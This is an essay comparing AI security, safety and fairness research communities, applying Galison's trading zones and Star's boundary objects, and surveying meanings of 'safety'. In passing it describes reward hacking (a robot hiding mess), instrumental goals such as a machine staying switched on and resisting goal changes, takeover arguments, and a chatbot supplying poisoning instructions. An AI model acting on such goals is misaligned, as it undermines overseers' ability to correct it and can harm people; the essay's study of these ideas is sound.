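# Why AI security, safety and fairness researchers misunderstand one another, and what it costs

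## The three communities and the ways they misunderstand one another

Three research communities study what can go wrong with artificial intelligence (AI). The security community works on deliberate attacks on AI systems and defences against them. The safety community works on serious harm that AI systems might cause through their own behaviour, through misuse or because people lose control of them. The fairness community works on how AI systems distribute benefits and harms among people; many writers call the wider field around it "AI ethics". The three come from different disciplines and accept different things as evidence, but they share many terms. "Safety", "harm", "robustness" and "threat model" appear in more than one community's papers, often with different meanings, and readers who know a term from their own field rarely check what it means in another's.

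### Security

Security research on machine learning began largely with spam. Spammers rewrote their messages to get past filters that learned from examples, and in 2004 Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues modelled the contest as a game between a classifier and an adversary who adapts to it. The field, known as adversarial machine learning, grew quickly after 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small for a person to notice could make a neural network misclassify an image.

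Security researchers typically ask what an attacker with a given amount of knowledge and access can make a system do. Their results are working attacks, or defences that hold up even when the attacker knows how they work. Averages count for little, because a filter that stops 99 per cent of malicious inputs has still failed if an attacker can find one that gets through and send it repeatedly. They publish at general security conferences such as USENIX Security and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, at machine learning conferences, and at a newer specialist meeting, Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML).

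### Safety

The safety community has its roots in philosophy. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace it to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about existential risk, above all the risk that AI could cause human extinction. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who places himself mostly on the safety side, sets out the basic argument in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024). It rests on three premises: people can build a machine far better than humans at the skills needed to take over the world, they may do so fairly soon, and, unless developers take great care, such a machine may end up with goals that conflict with human welfare.

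Two ideas support the premise about motives. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any final goal is compatible with any level of intelligence, so a very intelligent machine need not be benevolent. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate goals, such as staying switched on, acquiring resources and keeping one's goals from being changed, help with nearly every final goal. Häggström grants that this framework is less certain than a mathematical theorem.

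What turned these arguments into a programme for engineers was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues. They framed safety as the prevention of accidents, and an accident as a case in which designers had one objective in mind and the system they built produced harmful, unexpected results. A cleaning robot served as the running example for five problems:

- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because nobody told it that vases matter.
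- Reward hacking: the robot, which earns reward for seeing no mess, covers the mess up.
- Scalable oversight: the robot has to learn what to throw away although its owner can check only a few of its decisions.
- Safe exploration: the robot should try out new ways of mopping, but not on an electrical socket.
- Distributional shift: habits that the robot learned in an office turn out to be dangerous on a factory floor.

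Amodei now runs Anthropic, one of the laboratories that build the most capable models, and much safety research takes place inside such companies. Safety researchers publish in the laboratories' own reports and at the large machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. A typical result is a demonstration that a model misbehaves under specified conditions, or a training method that makes it misbehave less. Roytburg and Miller observe that safety researchers often treat alignment, the fit between a system's goals and human ones, as a formal property to verify, and use benchmarks and red-teaming (staged attempts to provoke bad behaviour) in place of moral criteria.

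Roytburg and Miller also describe AI security as a related field that adapts safety's concerns to present-day systems. The dates do not support this, because Dalvi and colleagues were modelling attacks on spam filters twelve years before *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared. The two fields do overlap, however. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) cites a later agenda by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues that lists both resilience to adversaries and cybersecurity threats worsened by AI among the unsolved problems of safety.

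System-safety engineering is a separate and older tradition. Its practitioners work on aircraft, weapons, railways and nuclear plants, and look for hazards across the whole system of machines, operators and organisations. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* explains that the field's software methods do not fully carry over to neural networks, because they rely on a control structure that humans programmed explicitly, whereas a neural network acquires its behaviour in training. The two traditions also both claim the term "AI safety", which, according to ITPro Today's guide to the AI factions, *Doomsday to Utopia*, used to refer to practical matters such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing.

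### Fairness

*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) traces the fairness community to work on algorithmic bias, machine ethics, critical theory, and science and technology studies, which examines how societies shape their technologies. Books by Cathy O'Neil, Safiya Umoja Noble and Meredith Broussard brought the community's concerns to general readers.

Its best-known experiment is "Gender Shades", which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published in 2018. They collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and ran them through three commercial products that guess a person's gender from the face. The error rate never rose above 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men but reached 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women. A single accuracy figure for each product would have hidden this gap, and the study's method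 of breaking results down by group became a standard one.

Fairness researchers typically ask who benefits from a system, who is harmed by it and who got to decide. A result may be a measured disparity in a product already on the market, or an account of how an institution came to produce such a disparity. The main venues are the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). According to Roytburg and Miller, a safety researcher tends to attribute a failure to a badly specified objective, while a fairness researcher tends to attribute it to a social and technical system that carries old inequities forward. Some work spans both fields. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) applies three of the five problems that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* illustrated with a cleaning robot to real-world cases.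 The original paper sorts accidents by where the technical design process went wrong, and the 2024 paper looks for what that scheme leaves out.

### The letters of 2023

The divide between safety and fairness researchers became a public quarrel in the spring of 2023. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. The letter's first reference is to "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a FAccT paper in which Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell set out ethical problems with large language models.

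The four researchers rejected the letter within days. They agreed with several of its recommendations and had proposed some of them first, such as watermarks to tell synthetic media from real. But they wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these recommendations, in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They believe the harms of AI are already here and "follow from the acts of people and corporations", according to the summary in DAIR Institute's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

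In May the Center for AI Safety followed with a single sentence of 22 words, calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signatories, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Sam Altman of OpenAI signed it, though Fortune (2023) noted that he had criticized the March letter for lacking technical nuance.

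The history mostly supports Bender's view that the two fields were never one. She was objecting to the many commentators who saw one field splitting. Roytburg and Miller, for example, write of a "schism" and of fragments of what should be a unified effort. But Bristow and colleagues find that the communities come from different disciplines and in many cases "have not substantively interacted". Roytburg and Miller themselves give the two fields separate origins, and the publication records they use to measure the separation begin in 2020, too late to reveal an earlier unity. The tension was already several years old when it gained an audience in 2023.

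The choice of word matters in practice because researchers whose field split could return to the vocabulary they once shared, while researchers from two fields that were always separate would have to create one. Both accounts mostly leave out security, which has at least as much history of its own as the other two.

Blame is hard to apportion. Häggström expected to find each side telling the other to be quiet, but found that such calls came overwhelmingly from the ethics side. Bristow and colleagues record a different complaint from fairness researchers, that safety advocates had dismissed their concerns as "pet issues". Counting only the calls for silence would miss such dismissals.

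By 2026 the loudest arguments about AI had moved elsewhere. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of "fear-mongering" to get favourable regulation, according to *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025). The "Stochastic Parrots" researchers had used nearly the same word, but Sacks wanted AI to go faster. The Internet Governance Project (2026) describes a clash that summer between calls to slow development down and calls to beat China to it, and remarks that many of the leading players want to believe both. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that a junior Anthropic employee's warning in September that AI could end humanity drew 142 million views on X. In a June interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, the writer Jasmine Sun described "AI populists", who see AI as one more way for corporate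 elites to concentrate power and who vote and protest against data centres.

These are political camps rather than research communities, but they use the researchers' terms. As Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024) put it, everyone claims to support "AI safety", much as everyone supports "election integrity", but the meaning depends on the speaker.

### Three kinds of misunderstanding

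A dispute is verbal if it ends once both sides say what they mean by a word, and substantive if it continues because they disagree about facts or priorities. In 2011 the philosopher David Chalmers proposed testing for the difference by banning the contested word, asking both sides to restate their claims without it, and seeing whether they still disagree.

"Alignment" can mean different things to safety and fairness researchers. Suppose a firm trains a model to predict which applicants its managers would have hired, and the model marks women down because the managers did. A safety researcher who uses "aligned" to mean that a system pursues the objective it was given could call this model aligned. A fairness researcher, who asks whose values the objective represents, would not. If they avoid the word, the two can agree on every fact of the case, including that the model copies the managers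 and that the managers discriminated. Bristow and colleagues add that "misalignment" can sound like a euphemism to someone who has lost a job or a loan because of a biased system.

The opposite failure occurs when the communities use different words for the same thing. Fairness researchers write about "transparency" and safety researchers about "interpretability", and Roytburg and Miller point out that both deal with the opacity of models. The terms are not exact synonyms, because transparency work aims to give explanations to the people a decision affects, while interpretability work takes apart a model's internal mechanisms for auditors. Still, someone who searches the literature for only one of the terms will miss work on the same problem. To collect papers from both fields, Roytburg and Miller had to compile 114 keywords for safety and 102 for ethics.

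The quarrel persists mostly because people mistake a substantive dispute for a verbal one. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on safety, admitted that only months earlier he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" more or less synonymous. But safety researchers generally think engineers will eventually build autonomous agents that nobody can control, while fairness researchers generally think the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future. Bristow and colleagues regard this disagreement as arguably one of the root differences between the camps. The AI ethicist Meredith Whittaker has called existential risk from AI a "ghost story", and agreeing on definitions would not reconcile her view with Häggström's.

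Roytburg and Miller propose that a truly safe system must also be just. This widens the meaning of "safe", which may be a good idea, but a funder with one grant to give still has to choose between a study of biased hiring and a study of deceptive models.

Even the complaint that safety draws attention away from fairness is partly a question of fact. Häggström notes that the effect could go either way. If the total attention to AI's social consequences is fixed, any attention one field gains is lost to the other, but alarm about extinction might also increase the total. Erich Grunewald looked at several indicators of attention and resources for AI ethics after the letters of 2023. Most pointed to a net increase over the rest of that year, but it can't be attributed to the letters because too much else was happening, including the release of GPT-4.

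## Theories of how groups cooperate without a common language

Historians and sociologists of science studied this problem long before anyone disagreed about the word "alignment". In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Thomas Kuhn argued that when one major theory replaces another, scientists keep many of the old words but change what they mean by them. One of his main examples was "mass", which in Newton's physics stays the same however fast a body moves but in Einstein's, as physicists of the time put it, grows with speed. Kuhn held that physicists can measure the two in the same way only at low speeds, and that even then they are measuring different things.

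Philosophers call two theories incommensurable when no neutral language can express both without loss. If Kuhn was right that rival scientific theories are incommensurable, it is hard to see how people who mean different things by their central terms could work together.

In *Trading Zone*, an excerpt from his 1997 book *Image and Logic*, the historian of physics Peter Galison replied that physicists had managed it with Kuhn's own example, the word "mass". In the first decade of the twentieth century, four theorists disagreed about where an electron's mass comes from. Max Abraham thought the electron was a rigid sphere whose mass came entirely from its own electromagnetic field. Hendrik Lorentz thought it flattened as it moved through the ether, and Henri Poincaré added a force to stop Lorentz's electron from blowing apart. Einstein ignored the electron's structure and started from how clocks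 and rulers measure time and length.

Yet all four followed the same experiments, in which Walter Kaufmann and Alfred Bucherer deflected fast electrons with electric and magnetic fields to measure their mass. When Kaufmann's results contradicted his theory, Lorentz wrote that he was "at the end of [his] Latin", meaning he didn't know how to go on. Einstein doubted the results, but he worked out predictions for the experimenters to test. Each man knew how much the theories differed, and each thought the measurements were relevant to his own.

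Lorentz and Einstein predicted the same deflection but for different reasons, so an experiment measuring it could provide evidence against both theories but could never show which was right.

### Trading zones and the radar laboratory

Galison drew his explanation from anthropology. Two peoples can trade without agreeing on what the goods are, or even on what trade is. In the southern Cauca Valley in Colombia, some peasants would hide a banknote in one hand while a priest baptised a child. They believed that the note received the baptism instead of the child, and that once spent it would return to its owner and bring other notes with it. The landowners did not share this belief, but a peasant could still buy eggs in a landowner's shop because the sale required agreement only on the price. Galison uses the term "trading zone" for a setting where groups coordinate in this local, limited way.

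Peoples who trade without a common language often develop a pidgin, a reduced language with a small vocabulary and simple grammar. If children grow up speaking it, it can expand into a creole, a full language of its own. Galison argues that scientists do something similar, and his main example is the wartime radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

MIT set up its Radiation Laboratory in late 1940 to build radar around a British device that produced microwaves. Neither its physicists nor its electrical engineers could do this alone. The engineers could quickly calculate how an ordinary radio circuit would behave, but their methods failed for microwaves. A microwave's wavelength is about the size of the circuit's components, so energy leaks away from an ordinary wire or resistor. The physicists had Maxwell's equations, which describe all electromagnetic fields,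 but solving them for every pipe and cavity in a radar set was far too laborious for design work.

The physicist Julian Schwinger, whose group had to find usable rules, started from Maxwell's equations and gradually adopted a method from engineers. When an engineer needs to include a loudspeaker in a circuit, he replaces it on paper with a few ordinary electrical components that would give the same output for the same input. This is called an equivalent circuit, and it saves him from calculating how the loudspeaker's parts vibrate. Schwinger did the same for the hollow metal pipes that carry microwaves. The values of the hypothetical components came from field theory, and engineers could then use familiar algebra.

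Galison (1999), in *What can particle physicists count on?*, describes the division of labour in linguistic terms, with the physicists supplying the vocabulary and the engineers supplying the grammar, the rules for combining things. Galison rejects the word "translation" for this, and Lenfle and Söderlund (2019), in *Large-Scale Innovative Projects as Temporary Trading Zones*, stress his reason. Schwinger's glossary matched newly calculated quantities to newly built pieces of hardware, and neither side had these before the war, so there was nothing yet to translate.

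By the end of the war the pidgin had become a field, microwave physics. The laboratory's seminars turned into courses, and students could learn the subject without first becoming field theorists or radio engineers. The trade also changed the physicists. Schwinger later said that the radar work had taught him to leave out of a theory whatever the experiment at hand does not probe. After the war he applied this approach to renormalisation, the method that gets finite predictions out of quantum electrodynamics.

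The seating plan was part of what made the exchange possible. The laboratory first divided its room by the parts of a radar set, and a sound engineer from the Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer film studio shared a corner with two physicists. One experimenter there complained that seminars were too shallow to be much use and that written reports went unread. Lenfle and Söderlund contrast this with the Time Projection Chamber, a particle detector project at Stanford between 1974 and 1985. Its experts worked at scattered sites, never formed a common language and had serious problems with coordination. The project's manager eventually wrote that next time they should "build a circus tent to house everyone". The comparison is suggestive, but the radar laboratory also had 3,900 staff and the urgency of a war. Both cases also come from Galison's own book, so the comparison illustrates his theory but hardly tests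 it independently.

A pidgin leaves things out, as a two-volume physics textbook that James Bjorken and Sidney Drell published in the 1960s shows. They wrote the first volume largely for experimenters and the second for theorists. The first states without proof that electrons obey the exclusion principle, which means that no two can occupy the same state, and the second proves it. Even the central symbol has a different meaning in each volume. It stands for the wave function of a single particle in the first, and for something that creates and destroys particles at every point in space in the second. Readers of either volume can still agree on how a photon recoils from an electron.

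Galison, in *Trading with the Enemy* (2010), uses wartime radar research to answer the objection that "trade" suggests a bargain between equals. The physicists ran the programme and had far more prestige than the engineers, yet the engineers' way of calculating ended up inside the physicists' most abstract theory. Some linguists think that in unequal contact the weaker group often contributes the grammar and the stronger one the words. Galison suspects that this happened at MIT, though he offers the idea only as a hint. He also accepts that pidgins do not always grow. Some that Koreans and English speakers used during the Korean War disappeared when the fighting stopped, and "neutronics", a field that nuclear scientists, engineers and health physicists hoped to build after 1945, more or less died out.

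### Boundary objects and the Berkeley museum

*Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (Star and Griesemer, 1989) studies people who, unlike the radar engineers and physicists, cooperated for decades without developing a new language. Its case is the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at the University of California, Berkeley. Annie Alexander, an amateur naturalist and heir to a Hawaiian sugar and shipping fortune, founded the museum in 1908.

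The people the museum depended on wanted different things from it. Its director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted evidence for a theory of how changing environments drive evolution. Alexander and the amateur collectors wanted to preserve a record of California's wildlife before it vanished. The university wanted money and prestige, and the trappers wanted to be paid. Alexander complained in a letter that it was nearly impossible to get a trapper to kill an animal without hitting it on the head, which ruined the skull for science.

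Grinnell taught collectors exactly how to preserve a specimen, label it and record where and when they had caught it, rather than trying to convert them all to evolutionary theory. The rules were simple enough for an amateur and strict enough for a biologist. Because they covered only how to collect, people could follow them whatever they believed about evolution. Star and Griesemer conclude that "consensus is not necessary for cooperation".

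They explained the cooperation partly by standard methods and partly by what they called boundary objects. These are things or concepts that several groups use together, defined loosely in common use and precisely within each group. They found four types at the museum and did not think the list was complete.

- Repositories are indexed collections. The museum's store of specimens was one, and people could take from it what they needed without first agreeing on a purpose.
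- Ideal types are descriptions too general to match any single case exactly. A species is an example, since the concept describes no particular animal but gave collectors and theorists something to talk about.
- Coincident boundaries are outlines that groups share and fill in differently. Amateurs and biologists both used maps of California with the same borders, but the amateurs' maps showed trails and campsites and the biologists' showed ecological "life zones".
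- Standardised forms carry the same information from place to place. Collectors filled one in for every animal they obtained.

Galison regards boundary objects as a limiting case of his own idea, where the groups share a list of words but no grammar for combining them. Unlike the radar work, the museum's specimens never led to a new discipline, because, as he puts it, "a collection is not a discipline". The distinction is fair, but it need not count against the museum, which did what its very different supporters wanted.

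As the idea became popular, Star came to object to how people used it. In a 2010 essay, "This Is Not a Boundary Object", she complained that most of them had kept only its interpretive flexibility, meaning that different groups can read the same thing differently. They had dropped the practical arrangement behind the object, such as the notebooks, labels and filing systems that people need to work together. They had also dropped the constant movement between the vague version that everyone shares and the exact version that each group makes for itself.

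Star's complaint matters for AI because almost any contested word is flexible, including "safety". On her fuller definition, "safety" is not a boundary object unless the groups that argue about its meaning also share some work that the word helps to organise. A public database of AI failures, with one reporting form and an index that each community could search for its own purposes, would come much closer.

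### Coercion, merging and ambassadors

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans and the psychologist Michael Gorman thought that Galison had described only one of several kinds of trading zone. In 2007 they classified trading zones by how far one side forces the other to cooperate and how far the groups end up merging. *Trading zones revisited* (Collins, Evans and Gorman, 2017) restates the scheme and adds to it.

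| | The groups merge | The groups stay distinct |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly voluntary | Inter-language: they build a new common language, as chemists and biologists did in biochemistry | Fractionated: they share an object, or one learns the other's language, but each keeps its own practices |
| Mostly forced | Subversive: the dominant group's language and practices displace the other's | Enforced: one group carries out tasks for the other without needing to understand them, as galley slaves did |

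The voluntary cell on the right contains boundary objects and Collins's best-known idea, interactional expertise, which is fluency in the language of a specialty without the ability to practise it. Collins had spent decades among physicists who search for gravitational waves. In a test that *Nature* reported in 2006, he and one of these physicists answered the same questions about the field, and nine researchers in the field tried to tell which was the real physicist. Seven could not decide and two picked Collins. The test was small, and its questions needed no mathematics because the claim is only that an outsider can learn to talk like an insider.

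Learning to talk with another community can take decades, and the 2017 additions include two ways for a group to reduce that time. It can send a few members, whom Collins and colleagues call ambassadors, to live among the other community and report back on how its people think. Gravitational-wave physicists did this with astronomers because they needed the astronomers to point telescopes at the source of a possible signal. In December 2016, one physicist emailed colleagues that the astronomers "would prefer we send out more triggers than less". A group can also draw on what Collins and colleagues call referred expertise by recruiting people who already trained in the other community.

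Their other two additions belong in the enforced cell. A contractor who installs a seismometer to an exact specification doesn't need to know that it will help physicists discard false signals. This works only if the customer can specify everything in advance. Collins and colleagues learned this when they hired a software firm to build a program for their experiments. They expected the firm to adjust the work as it came to understand what they needed, but it charged extra for every departure from the specification, and they ended up employing their own programmer.

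They are most pessimistic about projects that collect contributions from many disciplines and expect them to fit together like a jigsaw. Somebody has to understand how the pieces fit, and that person would need interactional expertise in every discipline involved. They give examples of the other three additions but no example of a successful project of this kind.

These scholars also define "trading zone" differently. Galison reserves the term for places where established groups succeed in coordinating, while Collins and colleagues apply it wherever groups have trouble translating, whether or not they solve the problem. Much of their disagreement about how many kinds of trading zone exist is therefore about the definition. The rest is a difference of emphasis, since Galison is mostly interested in the new language that groups develop, and Collins and colleagues in the people who learn an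 existing one.

### Counterfeit boundary objects

All these theories explain how cooperation can succeed despite differences in meaning. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone, 2026) names one way it can fail: the counterfeit boundary object, a word whose meaning changes unnoticed as it moves from one field to another. According to the paper, people using a genuine boundary object cooperate knowing that they read it differently, but when the object is counterfeit, each side believes that the other reads it the same way.

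Their examples are psychological words that companies and regulators apply to AI agents, such as "learning", "memory" and "trust". A developer can correctly say that a model learned something in training, because training changes the model's internal settings. People can easily go on to say that the agent is learning from its conversations with customers, although those settings normally stay fixed once the model is in use. A manager who knows the word from working with people may then expect that an agent corrected once won't repeat the mistake.

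The proposal departs from Star and Griesemer more than Lasser-Chere and colleagues admit. Star and Griesemer's definition of a boundary object does not require anyone to know that readings differ. Their evidence could hardly show whether everyone at the museum knew this, since they concede that the surviving records let them say far more about Grinnell and Alexander than about the collectors, let alone the trappers. Lasser-Chere and colleagues also describe trading zones as places where communities independently develop their own meanings for shared words, which leaves out the jointly made language that Galison cares about most.

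Galison's banknotes show that a hidden difference in meaning is not enough to cause harm. A landowner who accepts a baptised note for eggs does not know what the buyer thinks the note is, but the sale still goes through. The manager is worse off than the landowner because the manager acts on the part of the meaning that differs, and stops checking for an error that the agent will make again. A useful definition of a counterfeit would also require that someone acts on the difference.

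With that repair, the idea helps explain false agreement. A counterfeit boundary object produces an agreement that disappears once both sides say what they mean, whereas a verbal dispute is a disagreement that disappears in the same way. People seldom ask for definitions when they seem to agree, so a false agreement can last much longer than a verbal dispute. David Chalmers's test for verbal disputes, in which both sides have to do without the word, works on false agreements too.

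No one knows how often this happens. The 2026 paper makes a conceptual argument and presents no data. It opens with Microsoft's response to the erratic behaviour of its Bing chatbot in 2023. Microsoft attributed the behaviour partly to long conversations that "confused" the model. Lasser-Chere and colleagues think that using such words led the company towards managing a personality, but they acknowledge that they cannot show it would have acted differently if it had used other words.

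### What the theories predict for AI

If Galison is right, a common vocabulary for AI risk will come from people who have to build something together, and a committee's glossary will do little to create one. Keeping an AI agent inside a test environment is a natural joint project for safety and security researchers, because it requires knowing both how the agent might misbehave and how intruders get out of such environments. Fairness researchers who study hiring or lending have no obvious place in that work. Safety and security researchers would therefore probably develop a shared language first, inside companies, where fairness researchers at universities may not hear it.

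Star and Griesemer's account offers more hope for groups that never meet in person. Security, safety and fairness researchers could go on disagreeing about what "harm" means as long as they kept compatible records of it. But they might adopt a common word and neglect to standardize their labels and forms, which cooperation at the museum Star and Griesemer studied mostly depended on.

The table from Collins and colleagues includes force, which is likely to matter more as governments write rules for AI. If a law required a developer to commission both a security test and a fairness audit, the two groups of specialists would be in the table's enforced cell. Each could deliver exactly what the law specified without anyone asking whether a fix for one problem had made the other worse. The idea of ambassadors suggests that a few bilingual people can do a lot to help communities cooperate. Counting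 how many members work together is therefore a risky way to judge contact between communities, although an arrangement that depends on a few people is also easy to lose.

If counterfeit boundary objects are common, asking people whether they disagree will be the worst way to find them, because those affected will say no. They should become apparent when two groups that have approved the same sentence act on it in incompatible ways.

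Galison thinks separation between groups can be a source of strength, and none of these theories treats it as a failure in itself. Theory, experiment and instrument-making in physics change at different times. When quantum mechanics overturned theory in 1926 and 1927, experimenters went on measuring spectra and specific heats much as before, so physicists could test the new ideas against familiar kinds of measurements. Galison compares this to a brick wall, which is stronger when the joints in one row do not line up with those in the next.

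Separate methods can also expose each other's mistakes. Around 1990, mathematicians and string theorists used entirely different methods to count curves of a certain kind. The mathematicians got 2,682,549,425 and the physicists got 317,206,375. The mathematicians then found an error in their computer program. If both groups had used that program, they would have agreed on the wrong number. Similarly, if AI security, safety and fairness researchers all relied on one set of benchmarks, a flaw in it would mislead all three groups.

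The analogy is imperfect because the AI communities may lack the strong reasons that Galison's groups had to deal with one another. The war pushed physicists and engineers together, and the mathematicians, who at first tried to dismiss the string theorists, took them seriously once the string theorists' number proved right. Some AI researchers, by contrast, doubt that the other communities' subjects are worth studying. But a clash of values need not rule out trade. Galison cites Boyd Fuller's research on water disputes in Florida, where farmers, tribes, environmentalists and regulators agreed on a limited set of recommendations without giving up their irreconcilable values.

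More seriously, separation brings these benefits only if results pass between the groups. The mathematicians looked for their error because the physicists' number had reached them. Galison likes the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's image of a cable, which is strong because it has many slender fibres. But Peirce added that the fibres must be "intimately connected", and Galison admits that the image cannot explain what connects scientists. A study that finds few links between the AI communities therefore does not show whether they are usefully independent or simply out of touch. To tell which, researchers would need to know whether a discovery in one community, such as a new attack that defeats a safety test, reaches the people elsewhere who rely on that test.

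## What "safety" and "harm" mean in each community

People who work on AI use "safety" for at least four things: keeping risk to a tolerable level, avoiding accidents as opposed to attacks, preventing a catastrophe, and getting a chatbot to refuse harmful requests. Another meaning, proposed at a US National Science Foundation workshop, is that a system is safe if it can explain its reasoning and its limitations (*Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI*, 2025).

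### Tolerable risk

The engineering meaning of "safety" is the oldest. ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for committees that draft safety standards, defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. By this definition, a safe car can still kill people, as long as the risk is tolerable, and somebody has to decide how much risk that is. For AI, *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening on openness and AI safety, calls for thresholds that reflect the harms specific to each sector.

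Some engineers don't accept any probability of loss as tolerable. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies lessons from industrial disasters to AI, defines a safety claim as a claim that the system cannot cause a loss in any state of the system and its surroundings that the analysts foresaw. One counterexample refutes such a claim, though a manager who works with tolerable probabilities could accept the same counterexample if it were rare enough.

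Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, objected that AI researchers often treat a system as safe when it does what people intended. To an engineer, that only means the system meets its requirements. Safety means that it does not harm people, property or the environment, even when it does exactly what its designers wanted. For example, a self-driving car may be required to get into the correct lane before a turn, but a safety requirement would forbid the lane change if it would force another road user to brake, accelerate or corner harder than a set limit.

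Khlaaf argues that even if a properly aligned system shared the other drivers' values as well, someone would still need to look for hazards that nobody had anticipated.

### Accident and attack

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes the two terms by whether the harm is intended. It defines AI safety as a system's ability to avoid unintended harmful outcomes, even when its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use are uncertain. It defines AI security as the system's ability to withstand intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations and so preserve its confidentiality, integrity and availability.

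They illustrate this with a message that arrives altered. To detect errors caused by noise on the line, the sender can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the message, which the receiver recomputes and compares. A checksum doesn't protect against an attacker, who can change the message and attach a new checksum to match. To detect deliberate changes, the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key. Engineers therefore need different tools against noise and attackers, even when the damage to the message is identical.

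*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of research on AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, adopts these definitions. But the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 counts malicious use as part of safety, as Lin and colleagues point out.

Khlaaf distinguishes the two by the direction of harm instead: safety protects the world from the system, and security protects the system from the world. This rule and the one based on intention usually give the same answer, but they can differ over misuse. Suppose a man asks an ordinary chatbot how to poison his neighbour, and it tells him. Under Khlaaf's rule this is a safety problem, because the harm runs from the system to the world. Under the intention rule it doesn't fit well in either category. The man intends the harm, which seems to rule out safety, but he has not attacked the system's data, algorithms or operations, which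 seems to rule out security. Lin and colleagues put harmful instructions under safety in their list of concerns for chatbots, but they put deliberate misuse to write malicious code under security. Their definitions were meant to settle who works on what, but they don't settle it for misuse, which is one of the main worries about chatbots.

### How the word widened and narrowed

In the 2000s, people who worried about machines more intelligent than humans often spoke of "friendly AI". Around 2015, many of them adopted the term "AI safety". It also covered more ordinary problems, such as preventing self-driving cars from crashing, which helped make the subject respectable among machine learning researchers. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which uses a cleaning robot to illustrate its problems, dates from this period. For a while people also distinguished "short-term" from "long-term" safety,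 which grouped biased lending with car crashes and implied that any threat of extinction was far off.

The broadening worked well enough that some people came to call themselves AI safety researchers without working on extinction risk. Others then began using "AI existential safety" to distinguish the narrower subject, or preferred "alignment".

The meaning of "safety" widened further after ChatGPT. Albergotti (2024) reported in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* that by March 2024 the term covered everything from human extinction to whether image generators drew a diverse enough range of people. Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted separate names for "having AIs not kill everyone" and for getting banks to make fair loans with AI. He guessed that bias researchers were stretching the word to end work on preventing extinction. Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House's Blueprint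 for an AI Bill of Rights, thought the narrow meaning was the new one. She said that academics and technology companies' trust and safety teams had always used the term broadly, until the British government tried to restrict it to technical problems of future systems.

Each side therefore believes that the other changed the meaning of "safety," and both have some evidence. As early as 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* dealt with accidents in general. But in *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) find that the phrase "AI safety" has been used to refer to catastrophic risk since it first appeared. They quote a 2024 paper by several prominent researchers that describes "The AI Safety Problem" as a threat to human survival or a permanent loss of human power.

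Researchers who restrict safety to preventing catastrophes still have to define catastrophe. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) does so with two reference points. The baseline value is how well things go if nobody deploys the AI agent. The orthogonal value is how well they go if events take a course unrelated to what people want. This value is typically far lower, because people have already shaped the world to their own benefit. An agent that performs catastrophically undoes what earlier human effort achieved, rather than merely adding less than it could.

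Most AI users now encounter a much narrower meaning of "safety". Companies test whether a chatbot will write hate speech or explain how to make a dangerous chemical, and call this a safety evaluation. A model passes by refusing. A vendor can truthfully tell a hospital that its chatbot passed safety tests even if nobody tested its medical advice. If the hospital's staff take "safe" to mean that the advice is reliable, and check it less, they are dealing with what Lasser-Chere and colleagues call a counterfeit boundary object.

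### What the field should cover

Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose a broad definition, under which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. They expect that many safety researchers would agree with this if asked, but find that the field often uses a narrower definition in practice. Some people restrict AI safety to catastrophes from future systems, and others treat it as a branch of safety engineering. Under these narrower definitions, research on bias, privacy or misinformation counts as marginal to AI safety or outside it.

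They ask what a concept of AI safety is for, then choose the concept that best serves those purposes. The two purposes they name are to explain why the field's typical projects belong together and to help reduce harm.

On explanation, they point out that most technical safety work consists of experiments on existing models. Methods for looking inside a model, or for training it on human preferences, work equally well against large and small harms. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in its training text. A definition limited to catastrophes would cover only part of this work, and one limited to engineering would exclude the philosophical arguments about power-seeking machines that started the field.

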